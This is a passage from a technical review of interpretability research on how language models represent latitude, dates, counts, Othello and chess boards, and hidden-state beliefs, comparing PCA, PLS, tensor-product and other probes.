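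Unequal noise has a similar effect. For example, two neurons might both carry a feature with variance 1, plus independent noise with variance 0.1 in one neuron and 4 in the other. Both have the same covariance with the feature, so the first PLS component weights them equally and reaches an R² of only 0.49. The best readout relies almost entirely on the cleaner neuron and reaches 0.91, but PLS needs a second component to match it.

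Country labels can also raise the number of PLS components needed. If the activations contain only perpendicular country labels and every country has the same number of places in the list, the first component gives each label a weight proportional to the country's latitude, which is exactly what a probe needs. If instead half of the places are in large countries and half are in countries with a tenth as many places each, the small countries get a tenth of the weight they need. When the two groups have the same average latitude and the same spread, the first component then explains 60% of the variance between countries, and two components explain all of it.

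Unlike an early rise in a top-*k* curve, a low PLS count could therefore occur even if the model encoded only country labels. Heinzerling and Inui's controls do not rule this out, because shuffling the answers also breaks the link between country and latitude. Researchers could test for it with a control task in the style of Hernandez and Andreas, assigning each country an arbitrary number and counting the components needed to predict it. If this took no more components than predicting latitude, country membership would be enough to explain the original result.

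### Circles and curves

A model can also represent a single number along a curve, which takes more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in circles, and that Mistral 7B does the same for days and months. To find the circles, they grouped similar features of a sparse autoencoder, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components of the result. The circle usually appears in the second and third components because the first is an "intensity" direction that sets its radius, so the whole shape is closer to a three-dimensional cone.

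Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation can split it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. They give latitude and longitude as an example of a pair that might separate into independent parts. The two coordinates of a point on a circle don't separate, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Their tests ranked the groups for days, months and years among the top 28 of 1,000 groups in GPT-2. They found few other interpretable examples and are unsure whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

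The dimension count for a circular feature depends on how the researcher expresses the target. December and January are neighbours on the circle, but their month numbers differ by 11. If the 12 months are evenly spaced around a perfect circle, a linear probe for the month's number has an R² of at most 0.63. The same two dimensions give a perfect score if the probe instead predicts the sine and cosine of the month's angle. Engels and colleagues trained circular probes of this kind after reducing the activations to five principal components to avoid overfitting.

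Longitude also forms a loop, and it needs the most components to reach 95% of the peak in three of Heinzerling and Inui's four models. Some of those components might straighten the circle into a line. The evidence for this is weak, because the break at 180 degrees lies mostly in the Pacific, where there are few places. Predicting the sine and cosine of longitude would be a simple test.

A linear probe can easily read a feature that the model represents along a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters it has seen since the last break. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts this count with an R² of 0.985. Yet the average activations for the counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of the variance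 among these averages takes six principal components.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the extra dimensions partly by the need to tell nearby counts apart. If 150 counts lay along a straight line, spaced widely enough to be distinguished despite noise, the largest would need an enormous activation. Transformers also rescale their activations between steps, which would push the largest counts closer together. A curve through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about the same length. The number of characters left in a line of text covers a smaller range, and two components capture 92% of its variance.

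The other reason is that a curve lets an attention head detect when the end of the line is near. The head can rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up, with a small offset, with the curve for the line width. This would not work with a straight line, because a linear map can only stretch or shift a one-dimensional representation.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe for the character count does best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86, and three principal components capture 96.8% of the variance among the average activations. Two of the components trace a circle as the count rises, while the third increases almost steadily, so the curve is a helix.

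A model can represent a number using several circles at once. Todd and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B for questions such as "What month is four months after June?", using seven dimensions for each of the two numbers. Six of these dimensions form three circles, with periods of 5, 10 and 20, and the seventh separates odd numbers from even ones. They chose these periods based on earlier work on how the model adds, so the seven dimensions describe a known mechanism and may not be the minimum.

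These figures describe how many dimensions a feature varies in, whereas a PLS count describes how many steps it takes to find a good readout. In the helix, one direction gives a fair estimate of the count it represents, but the activation also moves along two others. The figures of three and six are also not comparable with a top-*k* count, because they come from averages over many tokens, and averaging removes most of the variation unrelated to the represented count. In individual activations, that variation could push the same directions much further down the ranking.

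### Comparing PCA counts with PLS counts

A fair comparison uses the same activations, target, held-out items and threshold for both methods. Even then, part of the result is a mathematical certainty. In the formula for PLS, choose

$$P(v) = \left(1 - \frac{v}{v_1}\right)\left(1 - \frac{v}{v_2}\right)\cdots\left(1 - \frac{v}{v_k}\right)$$

This polynomial is zero at the variances of the first *k* principal components and lies between 0 and 1 at those of all later ones. With unlimited data, *k* PLS components therefore recover at least as much as the top *k* principal components. The same holds on the data used for fitting, although PLS may overfit sooner. Heinzerling and Inui's finding that PLS needs fewer components is thus expected, but the size of the gap is informative.

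The gap between the PCA and PLS counts depends on how highly PCA ranks the components that encode the target. A feature that lay entirely in the 1,000th principal component would need 1,000 components with PCA and one with PLS. A low PLS count therefore doesn't show whether a feature lies in high-variance directions. The two methods agree when a feature dominates the variance. For example, in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), the first PCA component and the first PLS component each contain almost all the information about the order of entities in a text.

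The methods also differ in how much they fit to the target. Each extra principal component adds one fitted number, its weight in the regression, whereas each extra PLS component adds a whole fitted direction, which has 5,120 entries in Llama-2-13B. Using only five components therefore protects much less against memorisation with PLS than with PCA. Scaling may also contribute to the gap, because Heinzerling and Inui used scikit-learn's PLS, which by default divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, while the library's PCA does not.

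The number of components at the peak also depends on the sample size, because held-out scores stop improving once PLS begins to fit noise. With many more than 1,000 entities, the peak would probably come later. The counts for 80% or 95% of the peak are less sensitive to small gains at the end of the curve, but they depend on the threshold chosen. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki show how much this choice can matter in their analysis of ratings of how pleasant English words are. Cross-validated R² rose only from 0.601 to 0.625 after the second component, so a rule that favours simple models would stop at two. Their significance test still detected the third and fourth components (p ≈ 10⁻²⁴ and 10⁻¹¹).

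Heinzerling and Inui raise a further objection to calling their subspaces small. The intrinsic dimension of activations is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the possibly curved surface where they lie, and estimates for other language models range from about 10 to 70. If it were 10 for Llama-2-7B, a 10-dimensional subspace with all the latitude information would not be surprising. Their PCA curves rule out the simplest version of this objection, in which the activations lie in a flat 10-dimensional subspace. Ten principal components would then recover everything, but 50 to 100 are needed. The activations could still lie on a curved 10-dimensional surface.

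### Newer models and targets with many parts

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, extended the PLS results to questions that compare two entities, such as whether one person was born before another. Five components predicted birth year, death year and latitude from Llama-3-8B with an R² above 0.8. Five were also enough for birth year in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers excluded entities that the model had answered incorrectly, which probably raised the scores. They also fixed the number of components at five, so their results give only an upper limit on how many are needed. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a full PLS curve for places or dates in a model newer than Mistral 7B.

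A good score doesn't mean that the model can use the information well. Five components were enough to predict latitudes, but Llama-3-8B compared latitudes correctly only 56% of the time with its best prompt, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) also uses rank-constrained probes, here for facts about the world. Its probe predicts the object of a relation by multiplying the activation by two matrices, the first of which reduces it to *r* numbers. The paper compares transformers with state-space models, which pass a running summary from token to token instead of looking back at earlier tokens. The first principal component is more dominant in transformers, but probes on only the top *k* components lost accuracy at similar rates in both kinds of model. Removing the top components also did similar damage in both. The paper interprets this as a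 sign that the dominant directions in transformers reflect their general structure more than factual knowledge.

When a target has many parts, the rank of a linear readout can exceed 1. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) uses reduced-rank regression, which finds the best linear prediction of many outputs that passes through only *r* dimensions. The outputs are recordings of brain activity from people listening to speech, so the result concerns the brain's response to language rather than a world state. Performance levelled off at a mean rank of 20 in one dataset and at tens of dimensions in the other two, while PCA generally needed hundreds. Subspaces fitted to other participants worked about as well as those fitted to the same person, so the low rank probably doesn't come from fitting one person's noise.

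## Board-game models, where the state has many parts

A game board, unlike a latitude, has dozens of parts that can change separately, so a linear readout of all its squares needs many directions, even if each square needs very few. Researchers can count these directions because they can calculate the true board state exactly from the moves.

### From colours to "mine" and "yours"

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the Othello model that most of this work uses. The model was trained only to predict the next move, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Nonlinear probes could recover the board state from its activations, but linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty did badly.

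Nanda and colleagues solved this by changing the labels. Linear probes for black, white and empty do not exceed 75% accuracy at any layer, while probes for mine, yours and empty reach 99.6%. To see why, let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *b* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc's colour is the product *m* × *b*. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of activation values, so it cannot compute this product even if the activation contains both *m* and *b*.

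*How High Is 0.6?* tested a linear predictor that is given where each player has placed discs but not which discs have been flipped. It reaches 76% for black, white and empty, so the linear colour probes, at 75%, recover no more than this simpler information. With the labels mine, yours and empty, the same predictor reaches 80%, while a probe on the activations reaches 99.6%, so the model must have tracked the flips.

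### Counting the directions

A standard linear probe computes three weighted sums per square, one for each label, which gives 64 × 3 = 192 directions for the board. Not all of them matter. The probe turns its three sums into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{e^{\ell_{\text{mine}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{yours}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{empty}}}}$$

Adding the same constant to all three sums multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Only the differences between the sums affect the probabilities, and three sums have two independent differences. One can separate empty squares from occupied ones, and the other can separate my discs from yours. This reduces the count to 64 × 2 = 128.

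The four centre squares hold discs from the start and can never become empty, so each needs only one dimension, to distinguish the two players' discs. The other 60 squares need two dimensions each, so the total is 60 × 2 + 4 = 124, about a quarter of the model's 512 dimensions.

Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes can also identify which discs the last move flipped. Because corner discs can never flip, this adds at most 60 directions, bringing the total to at most 184. The activation has enough dimensions for all of these directions to be perpendicular, but they don't have to be.

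### Why a dozen components are not enough

Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that a place's coordinates or a person's death year might be among the top dozen principal components. A dozen components could not represent a whole Othello board, which involves 124 separate quantities. If those quantities were uncorrelated, any 12 dimensions would recover at most 12/124 of their variance on average, or about 10%.

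Accuracy falls more slowly than this, because a probe only has to give the right label the highest score. Suppose that all 64 squares are independent, with three equally likely labels, and that a probe sees *k* of the 128 dimensions. If those dimensions treat all squares alike, each square keeps a share *p* = *k*/128 of its signal, and the other squares add interference. The ratio of signal to interference is proportional to

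$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Treating the interference as normally distributed gives the following accuracies.

| Dimensions kept | Share of signal kept | Squares read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% |
| 12 | 9% | 50% |
| 40 | 31% | 68% |
| 80 | 63% | 90% |
| 104 | 81% | 99% |

Real boards are more predictable. Nanda and colleagues report that guessing the most common label for each square at each point in the game is right 61.8% of the time. Squares are also correlated, since one move can flip a whole line of discs. A few dimensions should therefore do better than in the table. However, a linear readout from any *k* dimensions of the activations can explain at most as much of the labels' variance as the first *k* principal components of the labels do. Researchers could calculate this limit from simulated games, without a language model.

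### Tensor-product probes

Ordinary probes treat "C3 is mine" and "C4 is mine" as unrelated, although both combine a square with an owner. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that reuses these parts. It follows a scheme Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing combinations of symbols in vectors.

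1. A learned linear map turns the 512 numbers of the activation *h* into a matrix *B* with 52 rows and 2 columns, called the binding matrix.
2. Each square *s* has a learned vector $r_s$ of 52 numbers, which is the same for every board.
3. Each label *c* has a learned vector $f_c$ of 2 numbers, which is the same for every square. Lee and colleagues call the labels colours, although they mean mine, yours and empty.
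4. The score for label *c* on square *s* is

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c$$

5. A softmax turns the three scores for each square into probabilities, and training adjusts the map and both sets of vectors together to match the true boards.

The binding matrix is the only part that depends on the moves played so far. Multiplying it by a square's vector gives two numbers, and comparing these with the three label vectors shows which label applies to the square.

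The tensor-product probe reaches 99% accuracy, about the same as ordinary linear probes, with 56,582 weights instead of 98,304. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, retrained both kinds on the same games and measured 99.20% for the tensor-product probe and 99.37% for the linear one. The smaller probe is therefore slightly less accurate, with about a quarter more errors.

Lee and colleagues found that the label vectors need at least two dimensions. This follows from having three labels and would be true for any model. With one dimension, each label vector is a single number, and a label's score is that number times a value for the square. The label with the largest number scores highest if the value is positive, and the label with the smallest number scores highest if it is negative, so the middle label can never score above both of the others.

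In the trained probe, the first principal component of the label vectors separates empty from occupied, and the second separates mine from yours. The exact vectors are less meaningful, because a change in the map can compensate for stretching or rotating them. Cao and colleagues found that an angle between label vectors changed from 131 to 105 degrees between training runs, with no change in accuracy.

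### Editing the board

Even when a probe can read the board from a model's activations, the model may not use it to predict moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained smaller Othello models and found that linear probes could read the board even from a model with a single layer. Editing the board in that model's activations did not have the expected effect on its next move, but the same kind of edit worked in the middle layers of deeper models.

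Lee and colleagues therefore tested whether their probe's directions affect the eight-layer model's moves. To change square *s* from one label to another, they calculated the change in the binding matrix:

$$\Delta B = r_s (f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^\top$$

They converted this matrix back into a vector of 512 numbers with the pseudo-inverse of the probe's map, which gives the smallest change in the activation that best produces the desired change in *B*. Then they added a multiple of this vector to the activation at every layer, so each edit follows a single direction. They compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

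Across 1,000 test positions, the average number of wrong or missing moves fell almost to zero, even when an intervention changed several squares at once. In similar tests by Nanda and colleagues, the model made about 2.7 errors per position with unchanged activations. Adding ordinary probe directions reduced this to 0.10 for flipped discs and 0.02 for erased ones.

These edits show that the directions influence the model's moves. Ordinary linear probes did equally well in the same tests, so the edits are not evidence for the tensor-product structure over separate directions. Lee and colleagues also tried several edit strengths for every test position, so the results may be better than a single fixed strength would give.

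### Fewer dimensions or shared structure?

The binding matrix has 52 × 2 = 104 entries, so the probe reads the whole board from a 104-dimensional subspace, 20 dimensions fewer than the direct count of 124. The tolerance for errors alone can explain this difference, so it doesn't show that the model compresses the board. In the earlier table, 104 dimensions are enough to read 99% of the squares correctly even if all the squares are independent.

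Two baselines from Lee and colleagues support this explanation. The first replaced the model's activations with artificial ones, made by assigning a random vector to each combination of square and label and adding up the 64 vectors for each board. The second used boards on which every square had an independent random label. Tensor-product probes reached 99% accuracy on both, so an accurate readout from 104 dimensions is not evidence that the Othello model has learned a compact code.

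They also tested whether the ordinary probes' 192 directions simply lie close to a smaller subspace. They approximated the probes' weights using singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the best approximation of a matrix for any given rank. The rank-80 approximation has about as many weights as the tensor-product probe but is only 85% accurate. Reaching 99% accuracy requires rank 120.

This comparison matches the probes by number of weights. Their dimensions differ only slightly, 104 against 120, and part of that difference may come from the method. SVD keeps the weights as close as possible to the originals, regardless of how the changes affect the predicted labels, and Lee and colleagues did not retrain the truncated probes. Every 52 × 2 tensor-product probe is also a linear probe of rank 104 or less, so a linear probe trained at rank 104 from the start could fit the training boards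 at least as well. An even lower rank might be enough.

The tensor-product probe mainly adds a description of how the directions relate to one another. It uses the same 52 numbers to identify a square when predicting whether the square is occupied and when predicting who owns it. The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors are its neighbours on the board. The distances in rows and columns between two squares explain 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors are, compared with 24% for the artificial activations and 3% for the random boards. Some of the layout therefore comes from the statistics of Othello positions, but the model's activations contain more of it.

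Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model itself stores the board as a tensor product. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue more broadly that tensor products can account for linear probes in other networks, including large language models given simple sentences.

The layout of the board can also appear in far fewer dimensions than its contents. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applied PCA to the directions of Nanda and colleagues' probes, and the first two components reproduced the grid, with neighbouring squares next to each other. Two components can show where the squares are because the layout never changes, but they could not show which squares are empty in a particular game. The layout does not come entirely from training, since *Emergent World Representations* found a jumbled version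 of the grid in probes on an untrained model.

Training a model on two games is another way to separate shared structure from the number of dimensions. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained models with a width of 512 on pairs of Othello variants. Two separate boards would need about 250 directions, which would fit. But for a variant that flips only the outermost discs of a line, the probe directions in the early and late layers had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those for standard Othello (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular), so the model mostly reused the same directions.

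In another pair, the rules were identical but one game used scrambled names for the squares. Matching directions had a similarity of only 0.03, but a single rotation of one set raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The two boards have the same internal geometry, but this does not show how many dimensions they occupy together. The second game's directions could lie in a separate subspace, or they could be different combinations of the first game's directions. Calculating the rank of both sets of probes together would help distinguish these cases.

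### Removing a square's directions

The direct count gives two directions per square, but the model could store further copies of the board in other directions. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested this at the end of layer 5. They trained a probe for each square on 50,000 games, and the probes were 99.4% accurate on 10,000 others. They then removed from every activation the two directions that each probe used to distinguish its labels. New probes trained on what remained were 33% accurate, which they describe as no better than random. They conclude that the model has only one representation of the board.

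If probe accuracy truly fell to chance, that would be strong evidence against a second copy of the feature, because this test can detect even a poor copy. In the earlier example, where a clean neuron and a noisy one carry the same feature, a new probe still reaches an R² of 0.19 after the direction of the best readout is removed.

However, the 33% accuracy is suspiciously low, because guessing the most common label for each square and move is right almost twice as often. The remaining 510 dimensions should still carry most of the information about the other squares, which reveals the stage of the game and who owns the neighbouring discs. A well-trained probe should be able to use this information to beat random guessing, even if the model has no second copy of the square's state.

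The score may be an average that gives each label equal weight, or the new probes may not have trained well. In Nanda and colleagues' results, linear probes on an untrained model score 34% to 37%, also far below the 61.8% from guessing. A stronger test would report accuracy for each label, compare it with a probe that sees only the move number and the other squares, and include a control that removes two random directions.

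The large drop still suggests that most of the readable information about a square at this layer is concentrated in its two directions, with no equally good copy elsewhere. But the test doesn't measure how much variance those directions hold, so they could rank anywhere among the principal components. The whole board can also still take many dimensions, since each square has its own pair of directions.

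### Chess, where the directions outnumber the dimensions

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models on the text of 16 million human chess games. These models also have a width of 512, but a chess square has 13 possible states: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. By the same softmax argument, each square needs 12 directions, or 768 for the board. Pawns never stand on the first or last row, so those 16 squares need two fewer directions each. That reduces the total to 736, which is still more than the width.

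The directions therefore cannot all be independent, let alone perpendicular. Linear probes still identify the contents of squares with 99.6% accuracy in a 16-layer model and 99.1% in an 8-layer one, compared with about 75% in untrained models. This is possible partly because, as in superposition, few features are active at once, since a chess board has at most 32 pieces. Many combinations are also rare, so mistakes on them hardly affect average accuracy.

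Overlapping directions could make it harder to edit one piece without affecting others. Karvonen subtracted the direction for a piece that the model was about to move, then checked whether the model's new moves were legal on a board without that piece. The share of legal moves rose from about 41% to 92% in the 16-layer model. In one example, deleting a pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output. Overlap would explain this, but an edit that was too strong could also cause it.

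Sparse autoencoders give some evidence on whether a model has natural units that match individual squares. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained them on both games without board labels. The table gives their best F1 scores, which penalise both missed pieces and false alarms. "Best single feature" is the average score of the best-matching feature for each combination of piece and square. "All features together" is the score for a board rebuilt from every feature that reliably indicates a piece.

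| Game | Best single feature | All features together | Linear probes, whole board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The features together recover most of the board, but few individual features match one piece on one square. Some may respond to common arrangements of several pieces. The low Othello score for single features may also partly reflect the scoring method. Cao and colleagues report that the method leaves out empty squares but still counts them in the average, which limits the score to 0.667. The thousands of features in an autoencoder are all directions in the same 512-dimensional space, so these results don't change the number of dimensions.

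### The missing top-*k* sweep

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a top-*k* sweep on the activations of an Othello or chess model. Lee and colleagues' SVD is the closest result, but it ranks directions by their importance in the probes' weights rather than by activation variance, so a top-*k* curve could look very different.

Such a sweep would have to exclude the first move of each game, because the Othello model also has an unusually large activation at the first token. Cao and colleagues found that this activation has a length of about 300, compared with about 23 at every other position, so it accounts for about three quarters of the total squared length of a game's activations.

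The stage of the game is another likely source of high variance, because the board fills up as the game goes on. A few leading components could then predict much of the board by tracking the move number. Repeating the sweep at a fixed move number would remove this effect and show how high the directions for individual squares rank by variance, which none of the existing board-game results can establish.

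## Models trained on synthetic processes with a known hidden state

Researchers can use small models trained on artificial sequences to find out how many dimensions a hidden state needs and how much of the activations' variance it accounts for. The board-game studies leave both questions open. Researchers generate the sequences from a process with hidden states, work out what an ideal predictor would know at each token and how many dimensions it takes to represent that knowledge, and then compare the result with a trained transformer's activations.

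### Belief states

An ideal predictor has access to the rules of the process but not to its current hidden state, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after every token. The list of probabilities is its belief state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.6 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.2. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after token *x* is

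$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row *i* and column *j* is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* and emitting *x*. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the predictor starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state. After an A, its belief is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). A second A would change this to (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), and a B instead would change it to (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

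The three probabilities sum to one, so the belief varies in only two dimensions. Every possible belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle into a smaller region inside it, and repeating these maps over many tokens produces a fractal pattern of reachable beliefs. Beliefs about a process with *d* hidden states vary in at most *d* − 1 dimensions.

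### A predicted fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and fitted a linear regression from its 64-dimensional final-layer activations to the ideal beliefs. The regression's predictions closely reproduced the fractal.

They ran several checks against overfitting. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the remaining 80%. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the regression's error fell as the model's predictions improved. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, leaving the target fractal unchanged, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle.

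The regression found the fractal in a two-dimensional subspace, but it could not have used more than two dimensions because its target was three numbers that sum to one. The result therefore shows that the belief is linearly readable, but not that it accounts for much of the variance. Simplex (2025), the research organisation behind this work, later reported that plain PCA of the activations also reveals belief patterns, so these patterns must account for much of the variance. Before the first MLP, the pattern matched a restricted belief that adds up a contribution from each earlier token, as an attention layer can. The pattern was closer to the full belief after the MLP.

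In Mess3, each belief corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities, so the fractal might represent only the model's prediction of the next token. To separate the two, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. There are 36 possible beliefs about its hidden state, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the model agreed well with distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) and much less with distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The model therefore kept information it would need only for later tokens.

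However, the regression recovered this belief geometry only when it used the activations of all layers together. Counting dimensions at one layer could therefore miss a hidden state that a model represents across several.

### Five hidden processes at once

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested dimension more directly in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They combined several hidden processes, which they call factors, and asked whether a transformer tracks them jointly or separately.

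A small example shows why this matters. Take two independent factors with two states each, and let *p* and *q* be the probabilities of the first state in each. A joint belief lists the probabilities of all four combinations: *pq*, *p*(1 − *q*), (1 − *p*)*q* and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Because *pq* is not a weighted sum of *p* and *q*, this list varies in three linear dimensions. Storing *p* and *q* separately takes two dimensions and loses nothing. If factor *n* has a belief described by $d_n$ numbers, the two layouts need

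$$\text{joint: } \prod_n d_n - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{separate: } \sum_n (d_n - 1)$$

The experiment used three copies of Mess3 with the settings above and two copies of a process called Bloch Walk. No finite set of ordinary hidden states can generate Bloch Walk, but three numbers with two degrees of freedom are enough to track it. Tracking the five processes jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 5 × 2 = 10.

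At each step, every factor emits a symbol, and each combination of five symbols has its own token. This gives 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, which the model receives only as arbitrary numbers. Nothing in the input indicates that there are five factors.

The main model had four layers and a width of 120. At the start of training, about 100 principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance in its last-layer activations. This effective dimension dropped below 10 early in training and then settled at 11. Linear regression recovered the beliefs about all five factors.

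A model of width 120 is too narrow for the joint representation, which has 242 dimensions and needs 135 components to reach 95% of its variance, so wider models give better evidence. Shai and colleagues trained transformers with widths of up to 480, which could have held the whole joint representation, and these also ended up close to the separate one. Longer sequences made no meaningful difference. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time, learned less compact representations. One with a width of 64 needed about 16 components, still far below 135.

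The way a transformer produces its output explains part of this result. It computes a score for each token as a weighted sum of the final activation's entries, and these scores act as log-probabilities. When the factors are independent, a token's probability is the product of five symbol probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of five terms, one for each factor. Scores for perfect predictions therefore vary in at most 12 dimensions, two for each factor with three symbols and three for each factor with four, and a joint representation would not improve the predictions.

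This argument doesn't rule out unrelated variation in the other dimensions, which might not affect the output. Shai and colleagues also trained without weight decay, the penalty that helped concentrate features in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues. The fall to 11 components is therefore informative about training, even though the output favours separate tracking. The structure begins in the token embeddings, whose matrix has only about 12 sizeable singular values. This is the number needed if each token's vector is a sum of five vectors, one for each symbol.

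The factors don't have to be fully independent. In another experiment, each factor's rules depended on symbols that earlier factors had emitted. The beliefs still separate because the token reveals all of those symbols. The effective dimension fell to 10.

### Varying one factor at a time

An effective dimension of 11 doesn't show whether each factor has its own directions. Shai and colleagues tested this with what they call a vary-one analysis:

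1. Choose one factor, and fix the symbol sequences of the other four.
2. Run the model on many sequences that differ only in the chosen factor's symbols.
3. Subtract the mean activation of this group, which removes the contribution of the fixed factors.
4. Repeat for many fixed settings, pool the results, and count the principal components needed for 95% of the variance.
5. Do the same for each factor, and then for all five sets of activations together.

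If the five factors use unrelated directions, their separate dimension counts should add up to the count for the combined set. In the untrained model, the sum was far larger than the combined count, so the factors shared most of their directions. After training, the sum was 14 and the combined count was 12.

Shai and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as a small overlap, but the 95% threshold could produce it even without any overlap. For example, the five subspaces could be perpendicular and have equal total variance, with two components holding 96% of the variance in each Mess3 factor and 90% in each Bloch Walk factor. The next three components of each Bloch Walk factor could hold 4%, 3% and 3%. Reaching 95% in each factor separately would then take 2 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 14 components. Reaching 95% of the combined variance would take only 12, because more of the small components could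 be left out.

Shai and colleagues also measured the angles between the subspaces, because matching dimension counts would not prove that the subspaces are perpendicular. Even two lines at an angle of 10 degrees span two dimensions. The overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of factors, but only in the first two components of each. Those components, which have the most variance, were also enough to recover most of each factor's belief geometry.

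### Noise that links the factors

When the factors are independent, keeping a separate belief about each one loses no information. To create a case where it does, Shai and colleagues replaced each token with a random one with probability ε. An ideal predictor then can't determine whether the latest token is genuine. Since only a genuine token is evidence about the factors, and it is evidence about all five, this uncertainty makes the beliefs about different factors correlated, which five separate beliefs can't express.

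They tested noise levels from 0.1% to 50%. At every level, the effective dimension first fell to about 10 within hundreds of training steps. With noise of up to 5%, the final variance curve differed only slightly from the noiseless one. At higher levels, the models gradually spread into more dimensions later in training. Even with 50% noise, the final curve looked more like separate tracking than joint tracking.

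Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards separate representations, meaning that training tends to find them even when they make predictions worse. The results also fit a more general explanation, that separate beliefs about each factor provide most of the possible improvement in prediction and networks often learn the simplest useful features first. Testing a process in which the correlations between factors mattered more than the individual factors would help to distinguish these explanations.

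### Why variance and hidden state coincide here

These small models have almost nothing to represent except the hidden state. Every token comes from the five factors, so apart from the latest token and its position, only information about the beliefs helps prediction. The data has no topics, names or grammar, which could otherwise take up some of the top principal components. The sequences used for PCA also come from the same process as the training data.

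A model of natural text has to track far more variables than these synthetic processes contain. A model with a width of 4,096 could hold separate beliefs about 2,048 three-state variables, at two dimensions each, but a joint belief about just eight of them would need 6,560 dimensions. Shai and colleagues conjecture that this puts frontier models under extreme pressure to represent factors separately. The conjecture is plausible, and Othello models fit it. Treating every possible arrangement of 64 three-label squares as a separate state would take about 3 × 10³⁰ dimensions, while tracking each square separately takes 128, which matches a direct count of probe directions.

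However, even if a model tracked each variable separately, the leading components would not include every variable. If thousands of variables shared the variance equally, a probe on the top 20 components would recover almost nothing about a typical one, as with random feature directions in superposition.

### Belief states in pretrained models

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) come closest to a top-*k* sweep for beliefs in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They prompted Qwen-3-1.7B (width 2,048) with long sequences from hidden-state processes, without training it on them. For a three-state process, a probe on nine components predicted the ideal belief well only in the first few layers and in layers 20 to 26. A probe on 243 components predicted it nearly perfectly from layer 1 onwards.

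They tested only values of *k* that were powers of the number of states, so fewer than 243 components might be enough. But in the middle layers, even nine components were too few for a two-dimensional belief, although the prompts contained only the output of the process. So pretraining seems to leave other sources of variance in the activations even when the text is this simple.

Dai and colleagues also found that Qwen's behaviour was closer to prediction from a limited window of recent tokens than to ideal updating. The belief can be approximated well from recent tokens because older ones soon have little effect on it. In the Mess3 example, knowing the hidden state eight steps ago changes the probabilities of the current one by less than a percentage point. In OLMo-2-1B, probes recovered the belief with a high R², but replacing the entire activation with one from another sequence did not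 change the prediction as expected.

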